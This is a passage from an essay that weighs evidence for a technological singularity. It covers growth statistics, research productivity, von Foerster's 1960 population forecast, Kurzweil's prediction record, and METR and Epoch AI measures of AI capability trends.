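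Nordhaus allowed for this in his 2015 draft. He assumed that Americans spent an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour was worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. He put the total at about $135 billion a year, which would add 0.04 percentage points to annual growth since 1995. His assumptions actually give about $400 billion, so he seems to have divided by three twice. He also estimated the effect of statisticians missing improvements of 10 percent a year in consumer information products, which make up 2.5 percent of GDP. He put it at 0.025 points a year, but 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent. The corrected figures add up to less than 0.4 points a year, and Kurzweil's forecast was wrong by 1.3 points, so Nordhaus's conclusion still holds, though by a much smaller margin than he thought.

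The best evidence for Kurzweil comes from asking people how much money they would accept to give something up. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues did this in large online experiments, published in 2019. The median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Multiplying the sum by 250 million adults gives more than $7 trillion, close to the missing amount.

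But GDP doesn't value anything else this way. It counts bread at its shop price, although a starving person would pay far more. Nordhaus uses the example of water, whose total value is infinite if the alternative is having none. A fair comparison would add this kind of value for plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics as well as for search engines, which would raise growth in earlier periods too. Free goods could hide an acceleration only if the unmeasured gains have grown relative to the economy. Many people also use email and search at work, where GDP already counts any extra output.

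In later work, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson calculated that the productivity slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year by 2015, and that even the largest estimates of unmeasured benefits from the internet came to less than a third of that. The slowdown also affected many other rich countries, and it was no worse in those that produced or used more information technology.

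Free goods therefore explain part of the gap, and digital technology has made life better in ways that GDP doesn't measure. A simpler explanation for the rest is Nordhaus's earlier point that as computation gets cheaper, people use it for less valuable tasks.

### How much research each advance takes

Kurzweil's mechanism makes a more direct prediction about research. If better tools make the next advance easier, a given number of researchers should produce faster and faster progress. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as

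research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The growth rate for computer chips hardly changed, in line with Moore's law, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year, even though the computers chip designers used kept improving.

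This fits poorly with Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = abNW, in which the growth rate is proportional to N. He defined N as total spending on computation, but the reasoning is similar if N stands for research effort. Eighteen times the effort should then have made growth eighteen times as fast, but it only kept growth steady.

Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years.

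The formula measures research output as percentage growth, which is the right measure here because an exponential trend lasts only as long as researchers keep producing percentage gains. A 40 percent improvement therefore counts the same whether it adds a thousand transistors to a chip or several billion, although chip researchers have become vastly more productive if measured by the number of transistors added. The formula does miss some progress, because chip companies also spent money on lower power use and other improvements that transistor counts don't capture. This might account for part of the 18-fold increase, though hardly all of it.

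Research effort can't grow 23-fold again without drawing on many more people, and population growth is slowing. Davidson points out that a common kind of growth model therefore predicts slower growth over this century.

### How fast most technologies improve

Computing is also an unusual technology to generalise from. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee estimated yearly rates of improvement for 1,757 fields of technology, which covered 97 percent of American patents. More than 80 percent of the fields were improving by less than 25 percent a year. The slowest, mechanical treatment of the skin, was improving by 1.9 percent a year, which would double its performance in about 37 years. The fields that improved faster than computer chips were mostly based on software.

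The researchers couldn't measure performance directly in so many fields, so they used about 30 technologies with good performance records to find how improvement relates to patterns of patent citations. They then applied that relationship to the rest. Any single estimate may be badly wrong, but the contrast between computing and nearly everything else is large, and it agrees with direct measurements of technologies such as batteries and engines.

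The slow fields matter because most products depend on several technologies at once. Suppose computing accounts for a tenth of the cost of building a house. If computing became free, the house would cost 10 percent less, and any further savings would have to come from progress in materials, machinery or labour.

Another dispute is over whether major advances have become rarer. In 2023 the sociologists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used an index that is high when later authors cite a work but not its predecessors, as if the work had made them obsolete, and low when later authors cite both. The average fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

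Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the fall came from errors in the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, and missing references are much more common in the records of older papers. When they removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Other critics noted that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the index even if science hasn't changed. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline persists when they adjust for papers without references. They had also found in their original study that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell partly because the number of less disruptive works grew.

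Because the size of the decline is so doubtful, this index is poor evidence that science is slowing. It also doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs are becoming more frequent. There is stronger evidence that research productivity has fallen, because that evidence doesn't depend on citations.

### Electricity and the argument from delay

People who expect a singularity can reply that the effects of new technology appear late in national statistics. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. At first, owners often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor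 and rearranged factories around the flow of work.

Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026), a Fortune article, American productivity growth had dropped from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent afterwards. It recovered to around 3 percent between 1995 and 2004, then fell by about half. In both cases, the delay was followed by about a decade of faster growth, which supports optimism about AI more than it supports a singularity.

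According to Nordhaus, AI could differ from steam and electricity, which made workers more productive, because a superintelligent machine would replace the intelligence that workers contribute. An airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but if it goes from one to none, output per pilot has no limit.

Such a change could stay hidden in national figures until late. Suppose AI-run businesses make up 1 percent of the economy and double their output every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth would be 3 percent in the first year, an unremarkable rate, then nearly 6 percent in the third, 15 percent in the fifth and 24 percent in the sixth. Three years before the start, at the same rates, it would have been 2.1 percent. The early warning that Nordhaus hopes for might therefore come only a few years ahead.

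The example assumes, however, that prices don't fall. If the price of what these businesses sell halves whenever their output doubles, they never take in more than about 1 percent of spending, and total growth stays near 3 percent. This is roughly how computers could improve so much without greatly changing the growth rate. Anyone who relies on the argument from delay should therefore track AI's share of spending, much as Nordhaus's tests do.

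Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously draws on a much longer record. World output grew by about 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent by 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900, although the early figures are rough estimates. He attributes the rise to the feedback loop between population and technology that Kremer modelled. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers might restart it, because a growing economy can build more of them. He concludes that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. On this view, the steady 2 percent since 1900 shows that earlier inventions, including the computer, did not restart the loop, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI that can replace workers and researchers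 would do.

### Productivity in 2026

Some economists think the delay is already ending. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics inferred a large contribution from AI, because the information and communication industries had produced more with fewer employees in the third quarter of 2025.

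Use of AI at work may be too limited to explain such a jump. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of working hours that involve generative AI at 4.1 percent in late 2024 and 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. If AI made people a third more productive in the hours added between those dates, output would rise by about 0.5 percent. That would be a substantial effect for a new technology, but less than half the improvement Brynjolfsson reported. Use has probably grown since, and AI could also raise output through software that runs without a worker present, which a survey of hours would miss.

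Productivity figures are also very noisy. By the government's first estimate, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. If growth in a typical year differs from the long-run average by 1.3 percentage points, it takes about seven years of data to identify a lasting rise of one point with reasonable confidence. The figures for 2025 and 2026 therefore aren't yet enough to distinguish a lasting rise from a couple of good years, let alone identify the cause.

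A singularity of the kind Nordhaus describes would be much easier to detect once it began. In January 2026, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and calculated the range in which 99 percent of future quarters should fall. Annualised growth of 5 percent in one quarter would be within that range, so it would be weak evidence of a singularity. Growth of 10 percent would be far outside it, though a rebound from a recession, war or epidemic could also produce that. FAI quotes Elon Musk's forecast that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. If he is right about double-digit growth, it should appear in the national accounts by around the middle of 2027.

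## What happened when growth curves were extrapolated

Musk's forecast has until 2027 to come true, but other growth forecasts have already reached their dates. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the boldest of these in *Science*, in a paper called *Doomsday*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

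The date was partly a joke, since it was also the day von Foerster would have turned 115. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Time magazine reported soon after publication that he didn't expect the population to become infinite. He wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate must run into disaster. But he and his co-authors took the equation seriously and defended it against critics.

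### The population formula of 1960

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling was due in about 34 years and the one after that in another 17.

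The paper also gave a reason why population growth might speed up. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may find better ways to keep its members alive. The paper's model therefore has the percentage growth rate rise with population size, as Kremer's model later did.

The formula fitted the estimates to within about 7 percent on average. In *Doomsday Friday*, Pielke (2026) recalls the authors' claim that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with rounded United Nations estimates.

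| Year | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

Demographers objected from the start. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote two years after the 1960 forecast that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". For the next three decades, he seemed to be wrong. Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026) describes a 1975 check in Science that found the population was ahead of the formula. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*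 (2026) cites an October 2026 essay in Science by the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote that hyperbolic growth had consistently outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

The demographers' forecasts were more accurate over a longer period. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the real figure than the formula's 6.9 billion. Its demographers expected growth to slow eventually, which the formula didn't allow for.

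### Why the failure took so long to show

Population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, three years after von Foerster's paper appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Yet the population didn't fall below the formula's predictions until around 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

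Comparing growth rates instead of totals explains the delay. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or only 1.6 percent in 1963. The real population was growing much faster and built up a lead of more than 10 percent. The two growth rates crossed in the mid-1970s, at about 1.9 percent. By 1993 the formula required 2.9 percent, nearly twice the real rate, and the lead had gone. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to 1961, and *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) dates the breakdown of the feedback between population size and growth to the 1950s. So the mechanism may have failed before the formula was published, though the formula's forecasts continued to look good for another thirty years.

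Plotting 1 divided by the population, as Yakovenko (2025) does in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, would have exposed the problem sooner. On this plot, a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 is a straight line that reaches zero at the date of the mathematical singularity. With population in billions, the plotted value fell by about 0.085 between 1960 and 1975, but only by about 0.058 between 1975 and 1990. On a straight line, the two drops would have been equal. By 1990 the curve was clearly bending away from zero, although the population was still above the formula's value.

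The exact date was also less certain than it looked. The 1960 paper gave a margin of five and a half years, but this covered only errors in fitting one formula, not the possibility that the formula was wrong. Yakovenko describes a later study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried final dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. They could fit the data with each date by changing the exponent, to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

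### A real feedback that stopped working

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung that hyperbolic population growth could never have continued, because biology limits how many children a woman can have. Growth had accelerated mostly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality was low, saving more children could add little to the growth rate. People had also begun to want smaller families, and surveys now find that people almost everywhere want about two children.

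Still, Ediev thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback between population and technology. People kept inventing things after 1960, but the forecast failed because greater wealth no longer led to larger families. Anyone who predicts a singularity from a feedback loop therefore needs evidence that every step in the loop will continue, and a long record of growth can't provide it.

The long record may not describe a single process. Yakovenko finds slower growth before about 1700, then a hyperbola that lasts until 2000, and connects the change with industry and fossil fuels. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) finds three separate hyperbolic episodes, with transitions between them. These studies disagree about where the breaks were, but in both, growth switched from one curve to another for reasons the earlier curve didn't capture. Birchenall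 makes the same point with an imaginary observer in 200 BCE, who would have expected today's population by the year 1000 if they had extended the trend since farming began.

Instead of a singularity, Yakovenko forecasts that the world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and its estimate for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already above his peak. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so the UN estimate doesn't quite refute his forecast. But he assumed that the population would fall after the peak in a mirror image of its rise, which the data up to 2023 can't confirm or rule out.

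Birchenall's main criticism is that von Foerster treated a temporary demographic change as a universal law. To show that people now make the opposite mistake, Birchenall applied Japan's natural population loss of 0.77 percent a year to the whole world and announced that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A constant loss at that rate would still leave about two million people alive by then. He extends the warning to forecasts about technology and AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without accelerating forever.

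Population is only one case, though, and it had a limit that technology may not share. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz mentions that he had compared 1,000 population forecasts with what happened later. He concluded in his 1981 article on that comparison that forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years contained useful information, but that nobody could say much about population more than about 25 years ahead. For technology, the best comparable evidence comes from prices.

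### How far a cost trend can be trusted

In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and chemicals. For each technology, they fitted a rule to the data up to some past year, checked its forecasts against later costs, and then repeated this with other cutoff years.

Two simple rules forecast costs well. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better because production usually grew exponentially too, so the two rules gave almost the same forecast.

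If production stops growing exponentially, the cost continues to fall on schedule under Moore's law, but each further reduction takes longer under Wright's law. If Wright's law is closer to the cause, anyone extending a trend in computing costs must also ask who will buy the extra chips.

Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error after h years is

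s²(h + h²/m)

where s is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years of past data. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that repeats every year and so matters most in long forecasts.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical product that costs $100 today. Its price has fallen by 10 percent a year for 30 years, with shocks of about 15 percent, roughly like the price of solar panels.

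| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $59 | $29 to $120 |
| 10 | $35 | $12 to $102 |
| 20 | $12 | $2 to $66 |
| 30 | $4 | $0.40 to $41 |

Even after a price had fallen steadily for thirty years, a buyer couldn't be quite sure that it would be lower in another ten. Farmer and Lafond also found that one year's shock tends to continue into the next, which makes the real range of likely future prices wider. When they tested the method on 53 technologies, the forecast errors followed the expected distribution quite well.

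Solar panels have since provided a new test. Modules cost about 80 cents a watt in 2013. The central forecast, a fall of 10 percent a year, would have brought them to 25 cents by 2024, but the price dropped to around 10 cents. The forecast was 2.5 times the actual price, which was still inside the forecast's 95 percent range.

This supports extending a cost trend by ten years with a wide range, but it gives less support to precise dates. In the example above, someone who expected the price to reach $12 in twenty years could easily be wrong by more than a decade. Kurzweil's dates for computers that match the brain are uncertain for the same reason.

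The method's central forecast is always that costs will keep falling at the old percentage rate, with a slower decline as likely as a faster one, so it doesn't predict a break either. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, so their results apply to trends that were already established. A forecaster who picks a young technology because it has had a few spectacular years should expect larger errors.

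### Estimating a ceiling too early

People who doubt the singularity often reply that every exponential turns into an S-curve, which may be true but is of little practical use unless they can estimate when. In 1994 Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tested how reliable such estimates are by fitting logistic curves, tens of thousands of times, to artificial S-curves with random errors added. As a rule of thumb, the estimated ceiling was within 20 percent of the true one in nine cases out of ten, provided that the data covered at least the first half of the curve and each point was accurate to about 10 percent. With less of the curve, the uncertainty grew quickly.

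This is because the growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − A/K), so the percentage by which growth has slowed from its initial rate equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. Suppose we can measure the slowdown to within 5 percentage points. At half the ceiling, we would measure a slowdown of between 45 and 55 percent, and our estimate of the ceiling would be at most 11 percent too high or 9 percent too low. At a tenth of the ceiling, we would measure between 5 and 15 percent, and our estimate could be anywhere from two-thirds of the true ceiling to twice the true ceiling. At a twentieth, we might measure no slowdown at all and conclude that there was no ceiling.

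Waiting until the midpoint to forecast a ceiling helps only if the curve really is logistic. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to American census figures from 1790 to 1910, which put the midpoint in 1914 and the ceiling at 197 million people. The fit was excellent, and by the later rule of thumb the forecast should have been fairly reliable. But the US population passed 197 million in the late 1960s, after a baby boom that the earlier figures gave no sign of, and is now more than 340 million.

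Pearl and Reed predicted a ceiling on growth, von Foerster predicted growth without one, and both predictions were wrong. Modis's forecast that major milestones will soon become rarer could be wrong in the same way. His own rule would justify confidence in it only if the milestones follow a single logistic curve and have reached its midpoint, and he and Kurzweil disagree on both points.

### How often trends have jumped

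A forecast can also be wrong because a technology suddenly jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten jumps equaled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, even under different reasonable readings of the earlier trend. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

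The ten large jumps include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours, and the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. The list also includes the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern and New York's George Washington Bridge.

Ten in 37 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an ordinary trend will jump. AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities and chose many of the trends because someone had suggested that they might contain one. Some of the series also ran for centuries, so even a trend with one large jump spent nearly all its history without one. The choice of measure also matters. The Great Eastern was far larger than any ship before it, but it failed commercially, and shipbuilders took about forty years to build a longer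 one.

Some of the clearest jumps in past trends came without any acceleration beforehand. This matters for the argument about a singularity because a steepening curve is a useful warning only if trends accelerate before they jump. The highest known temperature for superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, rose from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 23 in 1973, then stayed there for thirteen years. In 1986 physicists found a new class of ceramic superconductors, and by early 1987 the record was 93. A forecaster who had studied only the curve would probably have expected the stagnation to continue.

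Chemists had improved explosives slowly for centuries, but the warning of something much more powerful came from nuclear physics. After the discovery of fission in late 1938, physicists could explain why a bomb might be possible, years before anyone built one. According to Nordhaus's figures, calculators had also barely improved for decades before the computer age. In these cases, people who understood the new mechanism were much more likely to foresee the jump than people who extended the curve.

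Discontinuities are therefore a reason not to be too confident that present trends will continue, but they don't support Kurzweil's way of forecasting. He expects a break after a long, smooth acceleration. Large jumps have often come without such an acceleration, and most changed a single measure while other technologies went on much as before.

### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has attached dates to enough of his predictions that other people can check them. In one of the best, from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he extrapolated the steady rise in chess programs' ratings to predict that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The extrapolation was reasonable because the programs' ratings were measured and the champion's rating was a known threshold on the same scale.

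Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009 and 2019 about a much wider range of subjects. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later organised two independent assessments by volunteers, who didn't have to agree with one another. The table's percentages for 2009 are shares of the volunteers' 531 individual judgements.

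| Assessor | Target year | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | About 24% | About 10% | About 67% |

A journalist at Forbes, Alex Knapp, also reviewed a dozen of the more prominent predictions for 2009 and called them mostly inaccurate.

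Part of the gap between 86 and 43 percent comes from how the assessors read the predictions. In many of them, Kurzweil claimed that something would be common. He wrote, for example, that most text would be created with speech recognition by 2009. The software existed by then and worked fairly well, so a generous assessor could give him some credit, but nearly everyone was still typing. He often predicted correctly that a product would exist but was wrong about how many people would use it. His "essentially correct" category also includes things he expected to arrive within a year or two of the deadline.

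The number of predictions also depends on who divides up the text. Armstrong found 172 statements for 2009 where Kurzweil found 147. Splitting one safe prediction into four raises the score, and so does giving a safe prediction the same weight as a surprising one. Kurzweil's forecast that people in 2009 would mostly use portable computers, lighter than those of 1999, was sensible but easy. None of these assessments compared him with a forecaster who just expected existing products to get cheaper and smaller, so we can't tell from them how much his theory added.

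The ratings from Armstrong's volunteers are probably more reliable than Kurzweil's own, because Kurzweil had an obvious interest in the result. But the volunteers weren't a random sample of experts, and they sometimes disagreed about the same statement. Even so, 43 percent is a respectable score for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Most people who tried this in 1999 would probably have done worse.

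The predictions for 2019 did much worse, and more than half the verdicts were plainly false. Kurzweil had expected people to use paper books and documents only rarely, and nearly all roads to have automated driving systems. Since the same person made both sets of predictions in the same book, the longer horizon is a likely reason for the drop in accuracy. But the later predictions also assumed much larger changes, which should have arrived on time if progress had accelerated as he expected. In most of the misses, he had predicted too much change too soon, as we would expect if he had overestimated the acceleration.

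An older set of forecasts suggests that accuracy depends as much on the field as on the forecaster. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel to assess the list and reported in 2002 that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Albright thought steady falls in the cost of computing had made those easier to forecast. Kurzweil's record fits this pattern. He did well where a measured trend led fairly directly to a product, and badly where medicine, roads or habits also had to change.

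One of Kurzweil's boldest predictions has held up better than most of those he made for 2019. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, when many AI researchers thought this would take far longer. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, people who held five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet's terms are much harder, with two-hour interviews by each of three judges, and Kurzweil has three years left to win.

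## The curves of AI capability

Kurzweil had to use the price of hardware to predict when machines would think. Researchers now measure what AI models can do, and most people who argue today that trends point to a singularity rely on charts of the results. The two best-known charts come from Epoch AI and from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

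A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR measures that length by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long the model takes. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate. In a simple form, the curve is

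p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might have needed much less than two hours.

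### The doubling time depends on the starting year

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

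The next table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon in the January analysis was 320 minutes.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
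| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the last date by two and a half years, much more than the uncertainty in the starting point does. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which spans about two doublings, or six months on the fastest trend.

No starting year is clearly right. Starting in 2019 uses the most data but includes models that could do almost nothing. Starting in 2024 leaves fewer than a dozen leading models, and the result depends on the tasks. The old set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies had recently expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, from a small base, and can't keep expanding it as quickly once it takes up a large part of their computing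 budget.

A statistical problem may also exaggerate the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models went through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which would make progress in those years look faster than it was.

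This doesn't account for the whole speed-up, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past the easy stretch, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Over the nine months from that model to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. A rate calculated from two models is rough, but this one is much closer to the recent trends than to 196 days.

### Why long horizons are unreliable

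METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. In January, only 31 of its tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for five of those. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data, and a few results can move the crossing a long way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours.

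The same list shows that the measured gain depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80 percent horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. The newer model could sometimes complete much longer tasks, but its reliability improved much less.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

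These results matter because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Most of METR's original tasks can be checked this way. A chart of such tasks could keep rising exponentially while progress on other tasks was much slower.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its data show a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The pace therefore rose once and has since been roughly steady.

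Steady growth in points doesn't contradict exponential growth in time horizons, because the units are different, as Elo points and winning odds are for chess programs. If horizons double every four months, 15 points a year means five points per doubling. The index covers many more kinds of test than METR's chart and also shows a speed-up in 2024, so the speed-up is unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. But the index doesn't show the pace rising year after year.

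### Which curve fits best

An exponential curve fits METR's data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

However, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days are hard to reconcile with a single exponential. The trend might be faster than exponential, in which case the doubling time should keep shrinking. Or it might consist of two exponentials, a slow one before 2024 and a fast one after it. Epoch AI's index fits the second explanation better.

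*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for a logistic curve. It treats the history of AI as three overlapping waves, each with its own S-curve, and adds the curves together. Jin and colleagues fitted this model to the cumulative number of famous AI systems since 1950. It put the current wave's fastest growth in 2024 and predicted that the wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough. Counts of AI research papers gave similar dates. The paper concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

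Their three-wave curve fits much better than a single exponential, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curve has about ten adjustable numbers and a count that has risen in three bursts was never going to follow one smooth exponential. The closest rival was a log-periodic power law, which physicists have used to model financial bubbles. On a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, the two were practically tied, at 168.6 and 168.9. In the three-wave curve, each wave fades, whereas the power law in its usual form has a speed of growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, so the score gives little basis for choosing between these outcomes.

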